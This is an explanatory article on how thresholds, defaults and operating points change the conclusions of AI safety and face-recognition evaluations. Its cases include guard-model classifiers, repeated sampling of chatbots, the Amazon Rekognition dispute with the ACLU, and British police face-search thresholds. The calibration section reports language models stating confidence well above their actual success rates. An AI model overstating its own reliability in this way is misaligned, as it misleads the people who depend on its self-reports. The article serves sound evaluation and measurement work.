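# How default thresholds and operating points decide what AI safety evaluations conclude

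## What is an operating point, and why does one system have many error rates?

An operating point is the full set of settings at which someone runs or tests an AI system, together with the error rates that result. It matters for AI safety evaluations, which measure how often a system does something harmful or fails to catch something harmful, because many of the systems tested don't give a plain yes or no. A face recognition program scores how alike two faces are, and a content filter scores how likely a message is to be harmful. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a question the first time and answer it fully the fifth. Someone has to turn these outputs into a verdict, and the choices involved (how high a score is high enough, how many times to ask, who judges the answer) can change the measured error rate more than switching models would.

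### From a score to a decision

According to its documentation, Rekognition, a face recognition service from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, compares two face images and returns a similarity score from 0 to 100. The customer, not the software, decides whether the faces belong to the same person, usually by picking a threshold. A threshold is the score at or above which a system acts, for example by reporting a match or blocking a message.

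Guard models, which are classifiers that label the prompts or answers of a language model as safe or unsafe, can work the same way under the surface. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, give the steps for theirs. The guard reads a text and then has to produce one word, "safe" or "unsafe". Before it produces either, it holds a raw number for each word, *z*(safe) and *z*(unsafe), and a standard formula turns the pair into a probability:

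p(unsafe) = exp(*z*(unsafe)) / [exp(*z*(safe)) + exp(*z*(unsafe))]

If that probability reaches the threshold, the system treats the text as unsafe. Wang and Li offer 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as ready-made values. A message that scores 0.4 is therefore unsafe at a threshold of 0.3 and safe at 0.5, though neither the message nor the model has changed. (A low threshold makes a sensitive filter, which is easy to get backwards.)

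Two numbers describe how well a given threshold works. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful or matching cases that the system correctly flags; it misses the rest. The false positive rate is the share of harmless or non-matching cases that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so each rate rises or stays the same. Raising it has the opposite effect. Reducing misses by lowering the threshold therefore usually increases false positives. This is why Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told GCN (2018), a trade magazine for government IT staff, that a single percentage cannot state an algorithm's accuracy. The standard practice is to plot two error rates against each other.

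### The ROC curve, and what its area leaves out

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is the usual way to plot a system's rates across thresholds. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) build one step by step in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*. They start with a threshold so high that the system flags nothing, so the true positive and false positive rates are both zero. They then lower the threshold in small steps, plotting the two rates as a point each time, until the system flags everything and both rates are 100%. At one threshold in their example, the system flags 31% of the positive cases and 5.4% of the negative ones. The line through all the points is the ROC curve, and each point is a different way to run the same classifier. NIST plots these curves for face recognition using at least 1,280 thresholds per curve, with false positive rates from 0.01% to 100%.

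A whole curve is awkward to put in a results table, so researchers often report the area under it, called the AUC or AUROC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and random guessing gives 0.5.

The AUC cannot describe the system at the setting in use. Howard and colleagues note that two classifiers can have equal AUCs while one of them does better at the threshold that matters. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) adds that the AUC weights all operating points equally, so it includes a system's performance at thresholds that nobody will deploy. A content filter that wrongly blocked 40% of ordinary messages would be useless to most companies, yet the part of the curve around 40% contributes as much to the AUC as the part around 1%.

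Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B, to classify text as safe or unsafe, either with written reasoning before the verdict or with the verdict alone. With reasoning, at the usual threshold of 0.5, it caught 76.9% of unsafe texts on average across its test sets and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When the researchers raised the threshold until only 1% of safe texts were flagged, the share of unsafe texts caught fell to 13.8%. On one test set, HarmBench, it fell from 89.0% to zero. Without reasoning, the model caught 40.0% at the same 1% limit. The reasoning mode had better overall accuracy but about a third of the recall at the strict setting. For Lynx 8B, a detector of made-up answers, reasoning gave a larger area under the curve but did worse wherever the false positive rate had to stay below 1%.

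The cause is how the scores are distributed. Chegini and colleagues tracked the probability of "unsafe" during reasoning and found that it tended to rise even when the text was harmless, in one case from 9% to 99%. Wrong flags then get scores near the maximum, as correct ones do, and no threshold can separate them. A threshold is useful only if the scores are spread out enough for it to fall between them. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, designed the last layer of a guard model so that it could produce intermediate scores for this reason. Asking a model to state its confidence in words works even less well, since it tends to use a handful of round numbers. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Chegini and colleagues ran with its reasoning switched off, scores taken from the word probabilities caught 30.6% of unsafe texts at the 1% limit, and stated confidence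 caught 10.0%.

### One filter, two honest advertisements

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 messages and 1% of them are harmful. This share is called the base rate. The platform's filter has two settings. The loose setting catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The strict setting catches 70% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless ones.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
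|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught (of 1,000) | 950 | 700 |
| Harmful messages missed | 50 | 300 |
| Harmless messages wrongly flagged (of 99,000) | 4,950 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 16% | 78% |
| Share of all messages handled correctly | 95.0% | 99.5% |

At the loose setting, about five in six flags are wrong, even though the filter flags only one in twenty harmless messages. Harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so the filter flags more harmless messages than harmful ones despite catching nearly all of the harmful ones.

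Suppose two vendors sell this filter under different names. One advertises that it catches 95% of harmful messages, and the other that it wrongly flags only one harmless message in 500. Both figures are true of the same software, but a buyer comparing them could easily conclude that one company has the better technology. Overall accuracy, the last row of the table, doesn't help either, because a filter that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of these messages, a higher accuracy than the loose setting has.

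The share of correct flags depends on the base rate as much as on the filter. With π for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, it equals

π·TPR / [π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR]

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, 95% of the loose setting's flags would be correct. On traffic where one message in a thousand is harmful, less than 2% would be. The threshold and both error rates are the same in all three cases.

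The same errors can give very different error rates, depending on what they are divided by. According to the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, London's Metropolitan Police ran live face recognition in 2024–25 at a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts were correct. The false positive rate was 0.0003%. The ten wrong alerts were about 0.5% of all alerts, but only 0.0003% of the roughly three million faces scanned. Neither rate counts the wanted people who walked past the camera without an alert.

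### Why a confidence of 80% need not mean an 80% chance

A score can be read as a percentage only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match real frequencies, so that cases scored 0.8 turn out positive 80% of the time. A poorly calibrated system can still classify well, because a threshold only needs the scores to be in the right order. For example, halving every score a classifier gives leaves its ROC curve unchanged, though a case that scored 0.8 now scores 0.4. The AUC also stays the same because, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, it depends only on the order of the scores and ignores calibration.

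AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* describes the similarity score as a measure of "how likely two faces in an image are the same person", and then warns that even 99% similarity does not guarantee a match. The chance that a match is right also depends on how many strangers were in the search, so a score does not correspond to any fixed probability. Amazon's wording could understandably lead a customer to misread a score of 80 as an 80% chance that the match is right.

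Language models that state their own confidence have a similar problem. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, estimate its probability of solving each one, and then try. After the researchers removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine problems, or 10.3%. It solved three of the eight problems it had rated in the eighties, or 37.5%, though a sample that small gives only a rough figure. The estimates still helped rank the problems. The model solved 23.5% of those it had rated at 75% or more and 7.1% of the rest, and the AUC was 0.714. The estimates are therefore useful for deciding which conjecture to try first, but should not be taken at face value as odds of success.

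Open conjectures are an extreme case, but models are overconfident on more ordinary work too. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. A more accurate model is not always better calibrated, either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate was not the one whose confidence best matched its results. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ranks the guard models Qwen3Guard and WildGuard among the strongest classifiers it tested, but finds their confidence estimates less reliable than a rival's.

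Poor calibration does a lot of damage if the operator picks a threshold of 0.8 because 80% sounds sure enough, but little if the operator tries several thresholds on labelled examples and counts the errors each one produces.

### The chance of at least one error in many tries

A case often has many chances to go wrong, rather than the single chance considered so far. A face search compares one photograph with every image in a gallery of stored face images, and a person who wants a harmful answer from a chatbot can ask again.

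Daugman, in *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, derives the formula in three short steps. Let *p* be the chance of an error on one try. The chance of no error on that try is 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, the chance of no error on any of *k* tries is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. What is left over is the chance of at least one error:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

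Daugman gives the example of a system that wrongly accepts a stranger once in 1,000 comparisons. If it searches a gallery of 200 people for someone who is not in it, the chance of at least one false match is 18%. With 2,000 people the chance is 86%, and with 10,000 it is 99.995%. When the false match rate per comparison, *p*, is much smaller than 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of people in the gallery, this chance is close to *k* times *p*. A gallery ten times as large therefore needs a false match rate about one-tenth as high to keep the same chance of a false match. In practice, this requires a higher threshold, which causes more misses.

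AWS reports a laboratory test of Rekognition at a threshold of 95 in which the software correctly rejected 99.99988% of non-matching pairs for the demographic group with the worst result, or 1.2 false matches per million comparisons. By the same formula, a search that amounted to a million independent comparisons at that rate would still return at least one stranger about 70% of the time.

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* uses the same formula for the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return someone above the threshold, but it notes that a significant minority of search algorithms do not follow the formula. Some adjust their scores so that the rate stays level as the gallery grows, and for those the rate has to be measured with a real gallery.

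For language models the tries are repeated answers to the same request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. On average that gives one harmful answer a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, since some days have none and others have two or three. (The shortcut of multiplying *k* by *p* would give 100%, which shows where it stops working.)

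Requests differ, of course, and some are far likelier than others to draw a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore give each query its own probability and replace the power with a product:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

A test with a few hundred queries can find no harmful answers even though a deployment with billions of queries produces some. The average rate of harmful answers also can't predict the effect of repeated attempts, because that depends on how the risk is spread across requests. Suppose a model answers harmfully 1% of the time on average, and someone sends it each request 100 times. If every request carries the same 1% chance each time, about 63% of them will produce at least one harmful answer. If one request in a hundred always gets a harmful answer and the others never do, only 1% will, however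 many times they are repeated.

### The settings that act as thresholds in a language model test

A chatbot test may have no visible threshold, but it still has an operating point, which depends on how the test is set up. Sampling temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is; at zero, the model always picks the most likely word. The number of attempts is the *k* in the formula above. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful, and it often has its own cut-off. The system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's message to tell the model how to behave. Filters, including guard models, may block a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user.

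Angell and colleagues state most of these settings. They put 313 harmful requests to several models and counted an answer as harmful if an automatic judge gave it at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. With one answer per request, at a setting equivalent to temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1.0, the same model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the same requests. The random seed, the number that starts off the sampling, also has some effect. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run agreed with the majority verdict of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts.

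Some of these settings push the result in a known direction. More attempts can only raise the share of requests with at least one harmful answer, a stricter definition of harm can only lower it, and a filter that only blocks can only lower harm and raise refusals. The effects of temperature and system prompts can't be predicted this way, so evaluators have to measure them for each model. The better setting is also not always the same across tests, so a score can depend largely on the choice of setting and test set. For example, Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which lets it through. Wang and Li list F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of flags that are correct, for both modes. On the ToxicChat prompts, the largest version scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On the Aegis prompts, it scores 91.4 in strict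 mode and 76.0 in loose mode.

### Defaults

A default is the setting that applies when the user changes nothing. AWS's Rekognition face comparison tool returns only faces with a similarity of 80% or more unless the customer sets a different threshold. The default for the classifiers in the Apple experiment was 0.5, the point where "unsafe" becomes the more likely of two words. This threshold is less neutral than it looks, because it doesn't account for calibration, the base rate, or which mistake is worse.

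Most users probably never change a default, because keeping it takes no effort or decision. Testers also have good reason to keep it, since it is what an ordinary customer would get. The company that sets the default therefore decides, in effect, how the system behaves for most people and what an outside test will find, even though it may not think the default suits the use in question. AWS accepts an 80% threshold for personal photo collections but recommends 99% where accurate matches are important. When the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Rekognition at the 80% default in 2018, Amazon objected to the setting. Grother took a similar view in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), saying that setting the threshold properly is always up to the end user.

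## Why did Amazon and the ACLU reach opposite conclusions about the same face recognition product?

Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organization, tested Rekognition at different thresholds, and each treated its result as a fact about the product. The ACLU concluded that police should stop using face recognition, while Amazon concluded that the ACLU had used the software wrongly. The two results are compatible, and much of the dispute was about which threshold resembled real police use.

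### The 2018 tests

The ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition to search 25,000 public arrest photos for every member of Congress, keeping Amazon's default match threshold of 80% (Snow, 2018, *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). Rekognition matched 28 of the 535 members, or 5.2%, to photos of other people. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of color, who made up about 20% of Congress, so Rekognition was roughly two and a half times as likely to falsely match a member of color as a white member.

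Amazon first replied that it advised police to use a confidence threshold of at least 95%, then raised the figure to 99% a day later. In *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, Matt Wood, who ran Amazon's deep learning business, called the default threshold good for general use but wrong for public safety (Wood, 2018). He had also repeated the search at 99% against a gallery of 850,000 faces and, according to GeekWire, reported that Rekognition misidentified nobody.

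Wood gave no figure for misses, and a program that never reported a match would also have misidentified nobody. To count misses, a tester has to search for people who are in the gallery. Nasir Memon, a computer scientist at New York University, told Route Fifty that misses start to increase when the threshold goes up to between 95% and 99%. Someone trying to avoid recognition might then need to change their appearance only a little.

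The ACLU's account was also incomplete. It did not answer when reporters asked whether it would retest at a higher threshold and look at missed matches. Nor did it publish its test data, as the technology review site Comparitech found when it repeated the experiment in 2020.

### What gallery size does to the result

Wood stressed that his gallery was more than 30 times as large as the ACLU's, which should have made false matches likelier. The formula for repeated tries shows how much likelier. Each of the ACLU's searches involved 25,000 comparisons, and 5.2% of the searches produced a false match. If *p* is the chance of a false match in one comparison, then

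1 − (1 − *p*)^25,000 = 0.052

which gives a *p* of about 2.15 in a million. With the same threshold and a gallery of 850,000, the chance of at least one false match per search becomes

1 − (1 − 0.00000215)^850,000 ≈ 0.84

If the ACLU had used Amazon's larger gallery, the same software at the same default threshold would have falsely matched about 84% of Congress, or some 450 members instead of 28.

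The calculation assumes that comparisons are independent, which is only roughly true. Some faces resemble many others, so some of the false matches added by a larger gallery would be for members who already had one, and the share of members affected would be lower than 84%. Rekognition could also adjust its scores as the gallery grows, as some search algorithms do.

Wood's test for Amazon found no false matches at a 99% threshold. If it covered about 535 members of Congress, the true false-match rate at that threshold was probably below seven per billion comparisons (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), at least 300 times lower than the rate at 80%. At that rate, the ACLU would have expected fewer than 0.1 false matches in its entire test, so Amazon was very likely right that a 99% threshold would have removed most or all of the ACLU's 28 false matches.

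Still, Amazon had changed the threshold, the number of photos and the choice of photos at the same time. Wood suggested that the ACLU's choice of arrest photos might have skewed its results, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology*, but his own choice of photos could also have skewed Amazon's. A fair comparison would have used the same photos at thresholds of 80%, 95% and 99%, and counted misses as well as false matches.

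The market research firm Forrester advised buyers to accept a false positive rate of no more than one in 50,000. If that means one in 50,000 comparisons, Rekognition's rate was about one-ninth of the limit even at the 80% threshold, yet it falsely matched one in 19 members of Congress.

### The later tests at 80%

In August 2019 the ACLU searched for all 120 California legislators in a gallery of 25,000 arrest photos. ACLU of Northern California's *Facial Recognition Technology Falsely Identifies 26 California Legislators with Mugshots* reports that the search falsely matched 26 of them, more than half of whom were lawmakers of color. One of the 26 was Phil Ting, who sponsored an ACLU-backed bill to ban face recognition in police body cameras. ACLU attorney Matt Cagle confirmed that the test again used the default threshold of 80%, according to Route Fifty's *Facial Recognition Software Incorrectly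 Flags 26 State Lawmakers as Criminals, ACLU Says* (2019). Amazon accused the ACLU of "knowingly misusing and misrepresenting" the product.

Amazon had a better case this time because the ACLU had known for a year which setting the company recommended. Judging by the cost of the first test, a second run at 99% would have been cheap, and it would have shown whether Amazon's objection was correct.

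Comparitech did vary the threshold. It searched for 530 members of Congress and 1,429 British parliamentarians in four sets of 25,000 arrest photos. The Daily Dot reported that it found an average of 32 false matches for Congress and 73 for Britain at 80%, and none above 95%. At 90% or higher, Rekognition misidentified 12 politicians, six of whom were not white. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that a stricter threshold removes the racial disparity along with most of the errors.

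The last column of the table gives the rate per comparison that each result implies, by the same calculation as above.

| Test | People searched for | Gallery | Threshold | Falsely matched | False matches per million comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU, Congress, 2018 | 535 | 25,000 | 80% | 28 (5.2%) | 2.2 |
| Amazon, Congress, 2018 | about 535 | 850,000 | 99% | 0 | probably below 0.007 |
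| ACLU, California, 2019 | 120 | 25,000 | 80% | 26 (21.7%) | 9.8 |
| Comparitech, Congress, 2020 | 530 | 25,000 | 80% | 32 (6.0%) | 2.5 |
| Comparitech, UK, 2020 | 1,429 | 25,000 | 80% | 73 (5.1%) | 2.1 |

Three of the four tests at the 80% threshold had similar rates of false matches, but the rate in the California test was more than four times that of the ACLU's first test. At the 2018 rate, the ACLU would have found about six false matches among the California legislators, but it found 26. The threshold and the gallery size had not changed, and Biometric Update's *ACLU calls out Amazon biometrics in fight to ban facial recognition* describes the database as probably the same one. The portraits, the mix of people in them or a software update could account for the difference, but nobody seems to have tested which. An 80% threshold therefore does not guarantee any particular error rate.

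### How the police were using it

The ACLU said its test resembled the way the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, used Rekognition. That office was the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged. *Using Amazon Rekognition to Identify Persons of Interest for Law Enforcement* (Adzima, 2017), a guest post for Amazon by the office's systems analyst, describes how he loaded 300,000 jail photos and built two search tools that each returned up to five faces.

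Adzima's code for the web version sets no threshold, so Amazon's default would apply. His code for the mobile version sets it to 0.85. The timeline in ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* gives this as 85%, which is probably what he meant. But Rekognition's scale runs from 0 to 100, so the code as printed would accept almost any face as a match.

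In early 2019 Gizmodo asked the sheriff's office whether it followed the 99% guidance, and a spokesperson answered, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." Deputies saw five candidates for every search and no scores, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Daily Herald. Getting five candidates every time suggests a cut-off far below even the 80% default. At the rate implied by the ACLU's 2018 test, searching 300,000 photos at 80% for someone who was not among them would return at least one stranger about 48% of the time, and would rarely return five.

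The office did this because it treated the results as leads and did not let investigators act on a lead alone. A correct match in its slides scored 96.03%, high enough to pass the threshold Amazon recommended on the first day of the dispute but too low for the one it recommended on the second. In a shoplifting case that Adzima describes, a search returned four faces with scores above 80%. Staff thought one looked familiar, and a detective then found a Facebook photo of the man wearing the same hoodie as the thief.

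Patrick Grother of NIST, who had agreed with Amazon about the ACLU's setting, did not think police always need a high threshold. When the suspect in a 2018 shooting at a Maryland newspaper would not give his name, officials ran his photo through the state's face recognition system. Grother told Route Fifty that the threshold can be close to zero in such a case, because investigators have time to go through a ranked list of candidates. A high threshold is necessary when there are too many searches, or too few staff, for people to check the results.

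That argument depends on how well people check. *About-Face*, an analysis by the US watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, warns that weak leads can make suspects of innocent people and result in unjustified searches or arrests. Deputies who never see the scores cannot tell a weak lead from a strong one.

Washington County also produced the only figure in the dispute for how often a search finds the right person. Before launch, a detective supplied 20 photos of people he could identify. Adzima's team ran the searches, picked the face that looked most similar each time, and was right for 75% of the photos. The sample is tiny, and the result depends on the team's judgment as well as the software.

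The ACLU's setting was therefore closer to known police practice than Amazon's was, and if anything stricter than the county's. But the ACLU counted every wrong face the software returned, before any person had looked at it. Its result shows how often an officer might see a stranger's photo. Neither side measured how often police would pursue the wrong person.

### Whose fault is an unsafe default?

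Snow replied that Amazon had "effectively admitted that its product is dangerous out of the box". In the ACLU's *Members of Congress Demand Meeting With Amazon CEO*, he points out that Amazon set the same 80% default for every customer without asking what they wanted to use Rekognition for. Amazon's website showed an 80% confidence score in an example of verifying users by their faces, a task for which the company now said 80% was too low.

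Amazon argued that customers have to choose a threshold to suit their purpose. Wood compared rejecting Rekognition over a badly chosen threshold to throwing away an oven because the wrong temperature burned the pizza. He added that governments could reasonably specify the threshold police must use. No single default suits both photo albums and criminal investigations, but that is also a reason to require police customers, which Amazon knew it had, to choose a threshold before they start searching.

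Amazon was also inconsistent about its own 99% threshold. After the Washington County report, a spokesperson told Gizmodo that it was not irresponsible for police to use Rekognition without that threshold. The head of AI at AWS defended the county on Twitter, saying that people reviewed every lead. Soon afterwards, according to POGO, Amazon published guidelines in which it again told police to use 99% whenever they identify people.

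The ACLU's call for a moratorium was always based on more than the error rate. Snow was also concerned that police could track protesters and immigrants, so he said that changing the threshold would not change the danger and could make it worse. A retest at 99% with no false matches would have weakened the ACLU's publicity but not its argument about tracking.

### A threshold objection that missed its target

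In January 2019 Amazon again cited thresholds when it disputed another study, *Actionable Auditing* by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, which had found that Rekognition made more errors when classifying the gender of women and of people with darker skin. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Wood objected that the researchers had not disclosed their confidence threshold and had used an outdated version of the software. He also reported that a search of one million images had produced no false matches at a 99% threshold.

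But that search tested face matching, while the study tested gender classification, a distinction Wood himself drew when he criticized the researchers for judging one feature by the other. The 99% recommendation applied to matching, so it did not address their finding. His more relevant evidence was a separate test of gender classification on more than 12,000 images, in which Amazon found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups. Differences between software versions may explain part of the disagreement. *Saving Face* (2020), a later audit, notes that Amazon had released new versions in response to the earlier audit.

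### Amazon's position now

Amazon has kept the 80% default and still recommends 99% for public safety uses. Some researchers have kept testing at 80%. *Mask-up* (2024), an audit of 13 face recognition systems on masked faces, deliberately used 80% for Rekognition rather than the recommended 99% because police had used 80% in practice.

Amazon has since reported that in the laboratory test of Rekognition at a 95% threshold, the software missed at most 0.03% of true matches in any of six demographic groups. The photos were sharp, well lit and unobstructed, so the result is a poor guide to searches with images from security cameras.

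Since June 2020 Amazon has barred police departments from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations, except to find missing people, so for police the ban now matters more than the threshold. The ban is still in the May 2026 AWS service terms. The terms do not specify a threshold, but they require any law enforcement agency that uses face comparison in a criminal investigation to disclose that use publicly, and to have a trained person examine the evidence before acting on an identification that could affect someone's civil liberties.

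Amazon may not know which settings its customers use. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* summarizes leaked documents about an upload in early 2024. The documents do not show what threshold or human review the military applied, and AWS said it had no visibility into customers' workloads. If false matches occurred at the rate implied by the ACLU's first test, each search of 3.5 million photos at the default 80% threshold would return seven or eight strangers.

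## What happened when British police raised their face-match threshold and then lowered it again?

In September 2024 British police chiefs learned that the software behind their national face search was more likely to suggest the wrong person when the photo showed a woman, a Black person or anyone aged 40 or under. They ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches producing a possible match from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month. British forces had now tried both settings, which no police force cited in the dispute between Amazon and the ACLU over thresholds had done. But the published figures count possible matches without showing how many were correct, so it is still unclear how many correct matches the forces lost at the higher threshold.

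### The laboratory test

The software, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan, searches the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photos (pictures police take of people they detain). An officer submits an image of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera or doorbell, and gets back the custody photos that look most like it. Police call this retrospective facial recognition, to distinguish it from live cameras in the street. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) of the test by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The Home Office commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute.

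The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) report *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the government released that December, describes how NPL tested the software. NPL used photos of 401 volunteers, most of them extras from acting agencies and the rest teenage police cadets. The photos included custody-style portraits, selfies, and pictures from phones and digital cameras. For the gallery that the software searched, NPL took about 180,000 real custody photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portrait was in the gallery, to see how often the software found the right person. Another 3,914 searches were for volunteers whose portrait was not in the gallery, so anyone the software returned was a false positive.

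With no threshold, the right portrait came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search with no threshold always returns somebody, so all 3,914 of the other searches would have produced a stranger. NPL's results with a threshold were:

| Threshold | Searches for absent people that returned a stranger | Searches that found the right person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
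| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds another 1.6% of the people in the gallery but makes false positives more than ten times as common. Lowering it further to 0.70 finds only another 0.8%, and almost a third of searches for people who aren't in the gallery return a false match at that setting.

The test was easier than police work, which weakens the otherwise clear case for 0.85. The photos were mostly sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and NPL warns that police may need to adjust the threshold for images of different quality. The national database is also about 100 times the size of the test gallery, so each search has many more chances of a false match.

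### How the threshold changes the size of the bias

At a threshold of 0.80, the software returned the wrong person in 9.9% of searches with photos of Black women and 0.1% of searches with photos of white women. The widely reported finding that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women comes from these figures. At 0.70, the ratio fell to about five, even though Black women had a much higher rate of false positives than at 0.80.

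| Threshold | Black women | White women | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 | none |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.2 | undefined |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 9.8 | about 99 |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 3.2% | 35.3 | 12 |
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 14.9% | 56.7 | 4.8 |

The ratio shrinks while the gap grows because no rate can exceed 100%. Black women's rate is already high at a threshold of 0.75, so it cannot multiply by as much as white women's rate can. Someone who wanted to play down the bias could truthfully quote the ratio at 0.70, where nearly three in four searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned a stranger.

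The ratio at 0.80 is also very imprecise. NPL's standard error for white women is as large as the rate itself, as one would expect if a single volunteer accounted for every false match. One more such volunteer could have halved the ratio. The difference between groups is not in doubt, however. If there were no real difference between white volunteers and the others, the chance of seeing one this large was less than one in 1,000.

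The false positive rate varied with sex and age as well as race. Black men had a rate of 0.4% at the same threshold, so Black women accounted for nearly all of the high rate among Black volunteers. Among Asian volunteers, the rate was higher for men (5.3%) than for women (3.0%), though that difference could be due to chance. The rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

With the threshold raised to 0.90, the software produced no false positives for any group, but it missed some groups more often than others. It found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of white volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers, whereas at 0.80 it had found about 99% of each group. A miss may leave a suspect unidentified, which harms the victim, while a false positive puts a stranger from the custody database on a list of possible suspects. NPL's fairness analysis concentrates on those strangers,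 most of whom belong to the same demographic group as the person in the submitted photo.

The make-up of the gallery matters as well. NPL's gallery had as many Black women as white women, which no British police database is likely to have. In the arrest figures that NPL cites, about 1% of the people were Black women and 13% were white women. If the national database had the same mix, it would hold roughly 190,000 photos of Black women, or 6.4 times as many as the test gallery, and 2.5 million of white women, or 84 times as many. Suppose that false matches stay within each group and that comparisons are independent. The formula for repeated tries then gives, at a threshold of 0.80:

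Black women: 1 − (1 − 0.099)^6.4 ≈ 49%

White women: 1 − (1 − 0.001)^84 ≈ 8%

The ratio falls from about 99 to about 6, and the gap widens from 10 to 41 percentage points. These estimates are rough, especially for white women, but they show how much the ratio depends on the test gallery.

NPL modelled who would appear as the top false candidate if the people in the submitted photos had the same demographic mix as people arrested. With no threshold, about four in every 100 searches for people who aren't in the database would wrongly put a Black woman at the top of the list. With a threshold of 0.70, that would fall to about one, because only 13% of those searches would return anyone. But Black women's share of the top false candidates would rise from 4% to 9%, because the threshold protects every group but protects white men the most and Black women the least.

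### What NPL means by "equitable"

NPL lists three conditions for considering a system equitable, and seems to treat any one of them as enough. The first is that performance is the same for every group, for example because nobody gets a false positive. The second is that the differences between groups are not statistically significant. The third is that the differences are inconsequential for the people affected, given how the police use the system.

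For false positives, the software meets the first condition at 0.90 and fails the first two at 0.80. At 0.85, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women, 0.4% for Asian men and zero for the other four groups, but the whole test produced only about eight false positives. NPL judged the differences too small to assess as statistically significant, so the software meets the second condition at 0.85.

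The software may pass at 0.85 only because the test was small. The 401 volunteers included 60 Black women. A test with ten times as many people could find a significant difference at 0.85 with the same software, and a much smaller test could easily miss the difference at 0.80. NPL acknowledges that fewer volunteers would have made differences harder to detect. Some allowance for chance is necessary, because even two groups that the software treats identically will rarely have exactly the same number of errors. But requiring only that the difference not be significant makes it easier for a system to pass when the evidence is weaker. A tester could avoid this by deciding in advance how large a difference would matter, and passing the system only if the data rule out a difference that large.

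The third condition depends on what officers do with the list of faces, but NPL evaluated only the algorithm. Its report therefore can't show whether the system was equitable as police used it at a threshold with significant differences.

### The month at the higher threshold

The government commissioned the testing in winter 2023, but the public did not hear of the result for about two years. Most of what is known about the months in between comes from National Police Chiefs' Council documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian and reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. After the warning in September 2024, the council ordered forces to raise the threshold. The documents record that this significantly reduced the bias but also "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained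 that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

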